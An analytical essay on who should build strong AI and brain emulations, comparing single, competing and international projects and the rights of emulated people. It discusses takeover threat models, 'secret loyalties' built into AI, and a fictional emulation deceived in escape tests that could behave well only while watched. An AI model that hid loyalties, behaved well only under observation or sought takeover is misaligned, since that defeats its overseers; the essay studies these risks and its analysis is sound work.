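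Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most deeply about how technology advances. Yudkowsky argued that nobody can dominate when progress is smooth, but that when it is steeper, the leader can dominate unless everyone shares. He put strong AI in a third category, where one further discovery could let its owner take over the world however much the competitors had shared before. Hanson asked for evidence that enough such discoveries existed. He thought that even twenty insights that each doubled an AI's power, multiplying it about a million times, would be "nowhere near enough" to overtake the rest of the world.

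So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected. The leading systems learned from vast amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content, and several companies are at the front instead of one. However, Hanson's favourite example of content, a hand-built database of common-sense facts called Cyc, did not lead to these systems. Yudkowsky's argument is also about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI. That stage may only now be starting, so the decade of close competition before it is weak evidence that competition will stay close.

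Peterson, Miller and Duettmann made a related argument for dispersing control in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written on behalf of the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit. They think "Who should rule?" is the wrong question, and that political thought advanced when people asked whether there had to be a single ruler. They argue that if designers can control the first strong AI well enough to give it good goals, they can also stop it from taking over. The designers should then release many AIs that serve different owners and hold each other in check.

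Those checks would work only if the AIs could not break into one another's computers, and Peterson and colleagues concede that the world runs on software that nobody can make secure. More secure designs have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. Start-ups ignore them because attackers prefer larger targets, and by the time a company is large, it finds it easier to manage its weaknesses than to rebuild. The market has therefore not supplied the security this plan depends on. In Hanson's version, leaks stop one firm from dominating, but Aschenbrenner sees them as the main danger because a leak that helps a domestic competitor also helps a hostile state.

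The usual objection to competing firms is that they would race. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), careless development is faster and easier than careful development, so a race takes time and money away from safety work and encourages secrecy. The least cautious developer may then decide the outcome for everyone. Having more developers can also raise the total risk. If three developers each ran an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 14%.

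*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which favours an allied public-private partnership, says that companies lack the legitimacy to make decisions for all of humanity, are less secure than states and have too few safeguards against misuse. But it also expects a national project to rush for national advantage, and warns that the project's concentrated power could undermine democracy. *Triple Risk* is also concerned with races between competing powers as well as between firms. Hastings-Woodhouse, who designed safeguards for a central project, accepts that a careless one might damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

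### Who may do the research

Goertzel mainly objects to two passages in Bostrom's book. In the first, Bostrom writes that an international project to build safe superintelligence would have to be an "extremely tightly controlled joint enterprise", perhaps with its scientists in physical isolation. The second is the passage about the United Nations and the single scientist. Goertzel calls this outlook "vanguardism" and reads the passages as a proposal to restrict the research to a small, government-approved elite. Bostrom only describes what such a project would need and what would be possible in principle, but the objection applies to anyone who does propose such a restriction. Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer whom Goertzel consulted, called the idea "the highway to tyranny", because the people with guns and money would soon control the chosen few.

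Goertzel also doubts that governments could enforce such a restriction. Nuclear weapons need special materials and expensive machinery and have no everyday commercial use, yet controlling them already strains international politics. AI would be harder to control because it needs fewer such resources and has more commercial uses. Delay would also have a drawback, since advanced AI might protect people from other dangerous technologies, such as engineered diseases.

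Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about how researchers will learn to make AI safe. Bostrom expected exceptional intellect to matter much more than trial and error. If he is right, a closed group of the very best people would lose little by excluding everyone else. Goertzel thinks people will learn by building AI systems, teaching them and watching how they develop. For example, researchers could study weak systems to learn what makes an AI behave well only until it is strong enough to turn on its makers. On that view, excluding most of the world's researchers would make the result less safe. Yudkowsky's warning about tests applies here too, because systems that behave well while weak may not do so when they are stronger.

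Goertzel admits that openness would let a terrorist group or dictator copy the code, but has a "strong suspicion" that such people would move more slowly than the worldwide community of developers. He gives no evidence for this. He also favours an "AGI Nanny", an AI that would police dangerous technologies for a time. He accepts that this would be a kind of police state, though a compassionate one. Tsegaye's question about who controls the few would apply to whoever ran the nanny.

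Goertzel presents OpenCog as an attempt to move the centre of AI research away from "mega-corporations" and towards volunteers, universities and start-ups, so the case for private teams is not a defence of large companies. It is a strong objection to a closed list of approved researchers, but a much weaker one to a rule that anyone's system must pass certain tests.

The enforcement argument is weaker for emulation, because inspectors could find a human emulation project by its thousands of microscopes and its data centre. By Goertzel's own comparison, such a project would look more like a bomb programme than a software project.

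### One project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made the fullest comparison of concentrated and dispersed development in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which Forethought published in December 2024 and revised in March 2025. They ask what would happen if Western countries, in practice mainly the United States, merged their strong-AI projects or closed all but the leading one. The answer depends on racing, the concentration of power, and security.

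A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain racing without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips would speed up the work and might lengthen the American lead, which would give the project more time to pause later. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. Bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas might also slow the single project. And if politicians had justified the merger by the need to beat China, they might find it hard to use the lead for a pause.

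Power would certainly become more concentrated. Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons:

- No competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would be easier, for example, to build in "secret loyalties", hidden biases that make an AI serve a small group.
- Companies that compete have to sell their best systems widely and cheaply. A single project could keep them for itself, leaving everyone else much weaker.
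- There is only one president and one set of senior officials. The fewer projects there are, the more closely each can be tied to them, and the less either side can restrain the other.

A well-designed project could offset some of this by letting many companies adapt and sell its models and by accepting limits on its political spending. But its leaders could reverse these policies, whereas a company with rivals must keep selling to survive.

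A single project would have more resources for security, but these might not make up for the stronger attacks it would attract. It would have fewer systems to defend, but if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small projects combined. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect a merger to help more against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the skill to keep trying and would have a stronger motive.

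They find it "very unclear" whether merging would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad on balance, because it would raise the risk of a coup or a permanent dictatorship and leave fewer people with a say in the future. They list many ways they could be wrong. Governments might be unable to secure several projects or to regulate a race between them. China might lack the chips to respond. Someone might design a single project with reliable checks, or a merger might prove inevitable. The danger of losing control of AI might also outweigh the danger of concentrated power. They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, and a reader who puts it much higher could accept most of their analysis and still favour a merger.

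A merger of rival projects may not be inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer projects but not necessarily one, since two can survive if revenue is more than double the cost of a single project. Regulators could also stop a leader from pulling too far ahead, for instance by making it sell rivals the weights of models built with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best model.

The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on good government. Hadshar and Davidson trust officials to regulate and protect several projects, but doubt that officials could run a single project safely. They acknowledge that good versions of both arrangements depend on the American government doing its job well, so they would put more effort into improving whichever arrangement comes about than into promoting either.

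This paper compares one project with several, and in either case the projects could be public or private, so citing it as a case for private control would be a mistake.

| | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Under state direction | The merged national project that Aschenbrenner forecasts | Separate state laboratories, or one project in each country |
| Under private direction | Yudkowsky's careful team, or a company that outruns its rivals | Hanson's competing firms |

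The two choices are connected in practice, because merging all Western projects would need the government's help. But most of the objections to a merged project would apply equally to a private monopoly, since it too would have no competitor to expose secret loyalties. The several projects that Hadshar and Davidson prefer might also be under heavy state control, with a central body approving each large step in training. A person can want several projects but, if there is only one, want it to be public. Hadshar and Davidson's paper is therefore consistent with Forethought's later *AGI and World Government*, which argued that a government would be a better owner than a company if one project ended up ruling the world.

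### Whether firms would compete to build emulations

By Hanson's reasoning, an emulation has little direct commercial value if running it costs more than any human wage. Djbinder's higher estimate was $4,000 to $16,000 per hour of an emulation's experience. Hanson expected the cost of a working emulation to fall by several orders of magnitude quite easily at first. A drop of two orders of magnitude would bring that estimate to $40–160 an hour, comparable to skilled wages.

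Yudkowsky objected that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it mad would also know enough to make it smarter, so the orderly market in Hanson's account might not last long. Developers would seek this efficiency by leaving out biological detail and checking whether the emulation "stayed sane". Yudkowsky called this "a completely unethical process", while Hanson saw nothing obviously wrong with it if the emulation had volunteered. Competing firms would have a strong motive to run such trials, since the first to undercut human wages could earn a fortune.

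There might be almost no competition until costs fell to the level at which Hanson expected dozens of groups to try. Schons's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for a human emulation is far above that level, although an early attempt need not cost the whole sum. A second builder would also need some prospect of revenue, and an emulation costing thousands of dollars an hour would offer almost none. Even in a free market, the first emulation could therefore have a single builder, with no rival firm to check how it treated the person it had copied.

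## The case for a joint international project or open development

A project could have many owners even if only one group builds it. Several governments could fund it together and vote on its decisions, or the researchers could publish their methods so that anyone could repeat the work. Nearly all the designs for a joint project are for strong AI, but the best-known argument for open development is about brain emulation.

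### A consortium modelled on Intelsat

A group of countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to build and own the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements that gave the United States most of the votes, and permanent ones replaced them in 1973. The philosopher William MacAskill adapts this arrangement to strong AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Other writers have taken the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces MacAskill's design and several related papers, justifies choosing Intelsat on the grounds that people would probably use strong AI mainly for commerce, not for war or science.

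The project would have nine founding countries. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence, and the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out so that China might be willing to join later. Other countries could buy shares, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

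The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the technical work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to train a model outside the project using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's approval. The larger runs would bring strong AI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in exchange for a lead long enough to stop and start the work safely.

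| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10%, half in equal parts and half by population | Not specified |
| Later members, including companies | 23%, for sale in stages | Countries only |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire, when to release a model and what limits to put on the goals developers give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the nine founders. One such limit would stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Forethought expects most of the benefits of an international project to come from giving other countries a say in these few decisions.

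MacAskill's draft treaty does not require the founders' separate consent, and without that requirement the design would not restrain the United States. Under the draft, two-thirds of the votes would be enough. The United States, with 52%, would need only about 15 more percentage points, which it could get from later members without persuading any founding ally. It might not need even those if the project counted only shares that carry votes. The American 52% would then be more than two-thirds of the total at the start, before anyone had bought the 23%, and also later if companies bought all of it.

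MacAskill adds physical restraints meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it succeeds. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt the finished model and give each founder a part, so that unlocking it would take at least six founders. These measures would be weaker against a patient insider, because the project has to unlock the model to use it, and whoever runs the machines might copy it then.

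The treaty would be temporary, and permanent arrangements would have to replace it within five years of strong AI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. Countries could then negotiate with a better understanding of the technology. But by that time strong AI might have made the United States too powerful to need a new agreement, which satellites never did.

A country could stay outside the project and remain in good standing if it attacked no member and could show that it had trained no model above the limit without permission. It would receive part of the project's profits and could buy access to some of its models and trade in AI products. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty. Only members could buy the most advanced chips, and a country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade. The United States could not withdraw that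 standing on its own, because this too would be a major decision.

### Whether the United States would agree, and in time

MacAskill thinks an international project is probably feasible, and the best feasible option, but isn't confident of this. Joining would let the United States share the cost, which could reach $1 trillion for a single training run by the end of the decade, and attract foreign researchers who might refuse to help one country dominate the rest. It would also give the United States priority access to chips and the machines that make them. If these benefits didn't persuade the United States to join, its allies could threaten to withhold the machines or sell them to China.

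MacAskill admits that such threats are far from anything governments would consider today, but argues that they would look different to countries that feared losing all their power within a few years. The same belief, however, would give the United States a stronger reason to keep strong AI for itself. MacAskill replies that the United States would give up very little, since it would still control most of what happens. That makes the plan easier to accept but a weaker check on American power.

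Bureaucracy could let a competitor catch up or lead to bad decisions about safety. American control of daily business would avoid much of the delay. Some decisions, such as whether to release a new model, would still need a supermajority, and a close race would make them urgent, so the arrangement works best for a project with a long lead.

The objection from excluded countries is harder to answer. MacAskill concedes that the list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". A project under the United Nations would be more legitimate, but MacAskill thinks it less feasible, since it would have to make concessions to authoritarian governments and might stall in the Security Council. Non-members would receive a share of the profits, partly out of fairness and partly to give them less reason to steal the model or start reckless projects of their own. This might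 well satisfy a country that could never have built strong AI, but China would have to give up a serious attempt to build it in return for a minority share in a project that the United States could always block.

### An allied partnership that starts small

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a similar alliance between the United States, its allies and companies. It would begin with an agreement on a pilot project, whereas MacAskill's project begins with a treaty and a full set of voting rules. The partners would invest more as they learned from the pilot, then bring in the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

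The partnership would also be only one of four institutions. Each country would regulate its own AI companies, at first by requiring notice of large training runs and perhaps later by approving them in advance. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would check these national systems and help share the benefits of AI. A separate agreement would bar countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified them. A country outside the alliance could therefore keep buying chips if it regulated its companies properly, whereas under MacAskill's plan it would have to join the project.

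Belfield's plan depends on chips being a good point of control. Many steps in making them have only one to three suppliers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each good covered by nuclear export controls. Belfield says the plan would be much less attractive if developers could build leading systems with far less computing power, or spread the work over many small sites.

Time is a more serious problem, because Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. If the AI Futures Project is right to forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, there would be time for a pilot at most. MacAskill's design, written partly for a moment when political opinion suddenly changes, might be quicker to adopt in a crisis because the text already exists.

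Neither plan mentions emulations, and rules written for AI would suit emulations badly. A treaty can limit the single enormous computation needed to train a model, but running an emulation takes a smaller computation that can continue indefinitely. Even the least efficient version in djbinder's memo would take more than two years to reach 10²⁷ operations, a more efficient one would take decades, and neither would be training. An emulation treaty would instead have to count microscopes and the chips in continuous use.

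Intelsat is also a poor financial model for this work because its members expected a return, and the first emulations would probably earn none. Governments would have to fund the work as they fund CERN, without expecting a profit. They would have more time to negotiate than the builders of strong AI. Respondents to the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that emulations, if anyone ever creates them, will probably come in the distant future, after strong AI, or both.

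### Why earlier emulation might be safer

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner. If it arrives while computers are slow, the first copies will be few and expensive, and society can adjust as they spread. If it arrives later, when computers are faster, its owners could run large numbers of fast copies almost at once.

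Sandberg's model of emulation development, from the same year, shows how large the difference could be. The suddenness of the change depends on whether computing power, scanning or neuroscience comes last. When computing power comes last, emulations of small animals give plenty of warning, and $1 million buys at most one human emulation. When neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough can follow a long period without visible progress. $1 million might then buy hundreds of emulations, or billions in the most extreme quarter of cases. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take those extremes. Neuroscience came last in 35% of the model's runs, but in 51% with a different set of computing data, so the model is a weak guide to which case is more likely.

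Computing power is probably no longer the obstacle, since enough chips to run an emulation already exist. An emulation built today would still be expensive enough to spread slowly, but each year of delay weakens that protection. djbinder estimates that the world's supply of AI chips could run about 2,000 emulations in 2026. If that supply doubled every year, it could run about two million by 2036.

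Hurrying would give lawmakers less time to decide who may copy an emulation or switch it off. Eckersley and Sandberg's argument holds only if a gradual arrival is worth more than extra years of preparation. That seems plausible, since governments seldom prepare for a technology they think is decades away.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before anyone fully understands them may be safer, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If many people had already been scanned when the neuroscience was ready, the first emulations could be many different people. If scanning came last, as Sandberg's model describes, a few brains might serve as templates for many copies, and whoever had chosen those few would have unusual influence. But emulation would also arrive most suddenly if the scans already existed and only the neuroscience was missing.

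### Why openness depends on computer security

Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger also depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They frame this as a question of whether people can keep control of the processor time they own. If they can, emulations can multiply only as fast as someone pays to run them. If processor time is easy to steal, a state or a criminal group could run thousands of copies of one loyal expert on other people's computers and use them to help break into more. Governments that expected this might attack first, and Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would then be more likely to destabilise relations between states.

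Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the case for openness also depends on computer security. If the computers that run emulations are secure, publishing the technology makes it safer, because many groups could find errors in the code and no group could get far ahead by keeping a method secret. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, publication may be more dangerous, because anyone able to break into a data centre would already have the software to exploit it. They find some arguments that computers can be made secure, so they tentatively favour open scientific methods and free software, which anyone may inspect, change and share.

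Companies mostly ignore the safer computer designs that Peterson and colleagues described, so computers are likely to remain insecure even though this may be avoidable. Open development would be safe only if somebody rebuilt at least the data centres that will run emulations before the first emulation arrives.

The size of an emulation gives some protection in the meantime. One copy needs at least 10,000 chips working closely together, so a thief could not spread it across home computers. They would have to take over much of a data centre, and its owner would probably notice. Carboncopies, a group that promotes emulation, argues that a malicious person's electricity use and hardware purchases would be just as conspicuous. It expects early emulation work to be open-source and sees no threat of large-scale violence from it. That view is too confident, because a hostile government could use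 its own data centres and the protection shrinks as chips improve.

A project could publish its methods and software, as some laboratories already publish animal brain maps, while keeping the file that holds a person's memories private. This would protect the person better than full disclosure, but it would do less to spread control, because the software is of little use to a group that cannot afford a scan. Only states and very large companies could afford one at the prices Schons expects. AI companies are among the few organisations that could pay, and they might find other uses for the published work.

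### What AI developers could take from emulation research

The main argument against publication is that AI developers would benefit long before anyone had a complete emulation. Researchers will first produce accurate models of single neurons, then of small circuits and of the rules by which connections change. Even a partial model that is useless as a copy of a person may contain a better method of learning, which AI companies have the staff, chips and money to exploit first. Flourish, a company with reported funding of $500 million, already hopes to find the brain's central algorithm.

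Emulation's safety benefits would come much later. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists three reasons Bostrom gave for thinking emulation a safer route to strong AI: people could understand emulations as they understand one another, emulations should share human values, and the huge investment in equipment would slow progress. The first two reasons hold only if the copy is nearly complete. A model with human learning ability but without normal empathy would be powerful but not reassuring. Using machine learning to fill gaps in researchers' knowledge would make the problem worse, because the result might be a capable system that no longer thought like a human.

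The argument therefore treats emulation research as harmful until it fully succeeds, and assumes that most projects will stop partway. Expert opinion gives this some support. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that a workshop rated emulation as potentially the most useful contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also the least feasible. Participants at an earlier workshop, in 2011, gave an 85% chance that brain-inspired AI would come before emulation. But they leaned only very narrowly towards the view that speeding up emulation would increase the danger from AI.

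djbinder found almost no contribution from neuroscience to recent AI progress, which is evidence against large spillovers so far. People who fear spillovers can reply that neuroscience has not yet discovered anything useful to AI, but would as a project came close to success. This reply is reasonable, but it makes their argument hard to test before any harm occurs.

The risk that published brain research will speed up AI depends largely on timing. If strong AI arrives within a few years, as many forecasters now expect, the research will come too late to make much difference. Such spillovers would be most dangerous if governments had halted advanced AI, which is also the main case in which emulation could come first. A halt would probably limit the large training runs that inspectors can detect. A published learning rule that let developers do the same work with far fewer chips would help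 anyone who wanted to evade the halt.

Brain maps are less risky to publish than learning rules because they do not show how a brain learns. Researchers could release the maps and scanning methods but withhold detailed results on how neurons change. This would give up part of what Eckersley and Sandberg wanted, since outsiders could not check the most uncertain step. It would also fail if one well-equipped laboratory published the withheld results. A joint project could forbid its members to publish them, but it would still need some way to restrain laboratories in countries that had not joined.

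## The case for the emulated person's own control

On another view, nobody should own an emulation, though state, private and joint projects would all give somebody control of one. An emulation that remembers a life, makes plans and can suffer would be a person, and it would be slavery for a state or company to own it.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, pointed out that anyone with access to the computer running an emulated person could erase or change them, or copy them without leaving a trace. Sandberg therefore wanted emulations to have strict privacy, and either legal protection for the hardware they run on or outright ownership of it, since it is in a sense their body.

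It would be expensive for an emulated person to own their "body" outright, because it would be much of a data centre. Somebody else would own the early machines, and the emulated person's control would consist of rights against that owner, such as a right to refuse work or editing. These rights would limit what any builder, whether a ministry or a start-up, may do with an emulation, but they don't settle who should build the first one.

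### What a volunteer can agree to

In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg compared a scan that destroys a living volunteer's brain to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Scanning after the volunteer has died avoids that problem, but by then the volunteer can no longer ask questions or withdraw.

The volunteer also cannot know how good the copy will be. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, explain that tracing software misses some synapses, which could leave the copy with missing memories. They expect different providers to offer different levels of detail, and perhaps only the rich will be able to afford the best copies. They want a minimum set of standard tests, so that a volunteer could agree to a copy only if it passes them.

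Nobody can test a copy's memory or skills without running it, and once it is running it may be a person who needs care. Sandberg thinks researchers would have a duty to care for brain-damaged emulations and might not be allowed to switch them off. It is unclear whether they could store a damaged copy and try to make a better one. Sandberg also described a harder case to Gizmodo, in which an emulation has rights but its existence is not worth experiencing or it cannot express its wishes. Families and doctors already decide for patients who cannot speak for themselves, often using a living will, and a donor could leave one for the copy.

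The people who run an emulation would have duties to it before anyone knows whether it feels anything. Sandberg's rule, "better safe than sorry", is to assume that the copy can suffer as the original could. Under this rule, researchers working on an emulated mouse would give it virtual painkillers or leave out its pain system. Sandberg leaves open whether a human emulation may volunteer for a lethal experiment if it expects to be restored from a backup.

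### Keeping a mind safe and treating it well

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that the usual methods of making AI safe would seriously wrong a being with moral interests. In their example, the fictional company OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma in the 2080s from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Governments in the story have banned larger AI models, which is the main situation in which emulation could come before strong AI.

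Emma begins as an incoherent average of her donors. Engineers adjust her by trial and error until she can think, and then test what she would do with power. They trick her into believing she has escaped. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, change her settings and test her again. They also use fear and stress to train her out of unwanted thoughts, and routinely delete whole copies of her. In the end OpenMind puts her on the market, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

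Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs done to Emma in this story: creation for OpenMind's ends, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, the stunting of her abilities and the denial of any political voice. The obvious remedies don't work well. If OpenMind kept backups instead of deleting versions of Emma, it would have more minds to look after and no plan for them. If it told her when she was being tested, she could behave well until her release.

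OpenMind might instead shape Emma to be willing, but she would have to consent to that process before she was able to consent to anything. Her consent would also have to be informed, and the process depends on deceiving her.

The company could reply that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise win. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasoned this way, together they would create the race they fear. Their answer is a good reason for a law that binds all companies, but it is little help to a company that really does have a ruthless rival.

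Emma's story is less realistic about scale. One stage of her training takes ten million years of her own experience in just under two years of real time. At five times human speed, the fastest that djbinder expects, this would need about a million copies running at once, about 500 times as many as all the world's AI chips in 2026 could run. A faithful copy of one well-chosen volunteer would also start with settled values, so engineers would have less reason to brainwash it. They would still have reasons to confine, watch and deceive it, because they could not be sure the copy was faithful or that the volunteer would stay trustworthy with new powers. Bradley and Saad want developers to delay creating such minds until they have resolved these problems, though they don't claim that ethical treatment is impossible.

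### One donor and two copies

Suppose a woman called Ruth agrees in writing to be scanned after her death and to work for the project as an emulation. The project makes two copies from the same file. Copy B starts work, and copy A refuses.

Whether Ruth's signature binds A seems to depend on whether A is Ruth. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that even a conscious emulation need not be the same person as the original. Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes a writer named Cerullo, who takes the opposite view that one identity can branch into several copies, each continuous with the original. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) cites a survey of cryonicists, who hope that preserving their bodies will allow a later revival. Only about half of them felt that an emulation would be them in the ways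 that matter, though cryonicists might be the people most likely to agree with Cerullo.

A may refuse whether A is a new person or Ruth. If A is a new person, Ruth could not sign for A, just as a parent cannot sign an adult child's employment contract. *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, proposes letting an ethics committee consent on a new mind's behalf, but only to its creation, and with a duty not to harm it intentionally. If A is Ruth, then A did sign, but courts normally award damages rather than force people to do personal work they have promised. Research volunteers may also leave a study at any time. B's agreement makes no difference, because A and B have had separate experiences since the project started them.

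The project might still want to pause A. It could justify this in an emergency, such as a break-in at the data centre or distress so severe that A cannot ask for help, because it can undo a pause. But a permanent pause is effectively a deletion. Outside emergencies, A should decide whether to be paused, and an independent person should have to approve any long pause that A has not requested.

Editing A to remove the refusal would make A a willing worker, but A's consent would be worthless for the same reason as Emma's. Resetting A to an earlier state, or keeping only the more loyal copy, would bypass the refusal in much the same way.

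Deletion is harder to judge because B would survive. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a publisher's summary of Sandberg's paper, lists this as an unsettled question. Sandberg suggests that emulations can have "partial deaths", in which someone destroys a copy and restores it from a backup, erasing only its recent memories. On that reasoning, B's survival becomes a weaker excuse for deleting A the longer A has run, since deletion after one minute destroys a minute of experience, but after ten years it destroys ten years of a life that B never led.

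Running A would also cost about $175–700 million a year, by djbinder's estimates, and A would do no work in return. A right not to be deleted can hardly include a right to that much of other people's money. Running A for an hour a day would cut the cost to $7–29 million a year, but A would then fall steadily behind the living world. Sandberg has asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. The project should answer that question and set money aside before it makes a second copy, because any later saving would harm A.

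### What the law would cover

The Common Rule, the main US rule on research with people, requires informed consent and review by an institutional review board, a committee that checks a study's ethics. It covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). Each agency has to adopt the rule for itself. AmeriCorps, the national-service agency, did so only in 2024, through *Protection of Human Subjects*, and a new agency for emulation might have to adopt it too.

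The rule also defines a human subject as "a living individual", in the wording given by Stanford's *Human Subject* (2021). CITI Program's *What Protections Apply to Deceased Individuals in Research?* concludes that research on dead people alone is therefore not human-subjects research, though other laws may apply to it. For Ruth and her copies, the position is roughly this:

| Stage | With federal money | With private money only |
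|---|---|---|
| Interviews and brain recordings during Ruth's life | Covered | Usually not covered |
| The scan after her death | Not covered | Not covered |
| Experiments on a running copy | Unclear: is a copy a "living individual"? | Probably not covered |

Privately funded research must still follow some federal rules. The Food and Drug Administration has its own definition of research, which, according to Marshall University's guidance, covers experiments that try out a "test article", such as a new drug or medical device, on a human subject. A company would probably need approval to put an experimental implant in Ruth's brain to record it, but if it only examined her brain under a microscope after she died, it would not be experimenting on a human subject.

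A private scan of a dead donor would mainly have to comply with state law. Every US state has an anatomical gift law, which lets people leave their bodies to research and usually lets relatives give the body if the dead person left no instructions. These laws cover the tissue, and their drafters were not thinking of a file that might become conscious. Ruth's contract with the company could cover the file, but after her death her heirs might be the only people able to enforce it, and they could have a reason not to. *The Right to be Uploaded*, another essay from the same institute, observes that treating an upload as the same person as the original would upset inheritance, and if A were legally Ruth, her heirs might have to give back her house.

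European law has different gaps. The Human Tissue Act 2004, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, generally requires consent for research on a dead person's tissue, whoever pays for it. That would cover a private scan, but again not the resulting file. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers files, but it excludes dead people's data and lets member states make their own rules for it. In Singapore, Nanyang Technological University's *What Is a Human Subject* uses the same words as the American rule, "a living individual".

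The file needs its own law because it could outlast the project. The Observer Research Foundation's *Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026) warns that someone could collect brain data now and reconstruct a mind from it once methods improve. It recommends that India treat such data as a special category and ban collecting it without consent. In The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora’s Brain Be Regulated?*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno noted that biologists faced many rules on experiments that might accidentally produce a "smart" animal, while engineers faced none on work that might produce a humanlike mind. He suggested that industry standards could require a review before each critical step.

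A government agency that funded emulation could make protection of the copies a condition of its grants, for instance by refusing to pay for a second copy unless the first agreed. Only investors, customers or a legislature could impose such a condition on a private team. According to Health Information & the Law, the head of an agency may also add requirements to protect human subjects beyond those in the Common Rule. A state that ran its own project would be in a more awkward position, because it would both employ A and write the law on whether A was a person.

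### Who would defend a copy

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, doubts that any single guardian would be enough. If scientists cannot be trusted with complete power over an emulation, neither can the officials who supervise them, because they are the same kind of people. There is also little solid evidence that review boards protect research subjects. Chomanski would let emulations spend part of their earnings on protection agencies that compete for their business, and leave any agency that served them badly. Countries could also compete for them as citizens and taxpayers.

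This plan would not help A, who has no earnings because the dispute is about A's refusal to work. Changing protectors would also help little unless the new one could obtain the file and a data centre to run it. Chomanski mentions a better arrangement for when the emulation is the same person as the donor, in which the donor hires the agency before the scan. Ruth could also leave money in trust for her copies, if the courts would recognise them as beneficiaries.

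Bradley and Saad propose taxing the use of AI systems that show signs of moral status, and taxing treatment that would harm them if they have it. Companies would have a reason to behave better even while philosophers disagreed about the systems' moral status. The tax would have much less effect on a government project, because the state would be paying itself.

### If copies feel nothing, or outnumber everyone

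An emulation might have no experiences. *Replication Ethics* notes that a working copy of a brain is necessarily conscious only if functionalism is true, which is roughly the view that a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Bradley and Saad reply that certainty is unnecessary. They think it is reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as an ordinary human's. People accept far less than a 1% risk from airlines or drinks companies.

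Those percentages are judgements, and they support some rights better than others. Sparing a copy pain does little harm if it turns out to feel nothing, but giving it a vote or half an estate takes something from living people, who certainly have interests. A 1% chance that a copy can feel is therefore a good reason to forbid cruelty to it but a poor reason to grant it citizenship.

The project's incentives are also a reason not to let it decide what its copies can feel. In *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, a 2015 blog post, Sandberg observed that institutions find it easier to treat simulations as morally irrelevant, because this avoids work and conflict. Once people have classed something as morally irrelevant, many of them have a motive to keep it classed that way.

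The other objection is that one person could make many copies of themselves. Sandberg asks what would stop someone from stuffing the ballot box with their own copies if copying is cheap, whether each copy would receive an equal share of the original's property, and whether inactive backups would count. The cost of running copies protects against this for now, but if the supply of AI chips doubled every year, within a decade there could be enough chips to run the copies needed to decide many national elections.

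One solution is to give each original one vote and one estate, and divide them among the copies. A and B would each have half a vote. But if the project then made eight more copies of B, A's share would fall to a tenth, so the project could dilute a dissenter's vote by copying someone more obedient. The rule also fails for a composite such as Emma, who has thousands of originals, some of whom might still be alive and voting.

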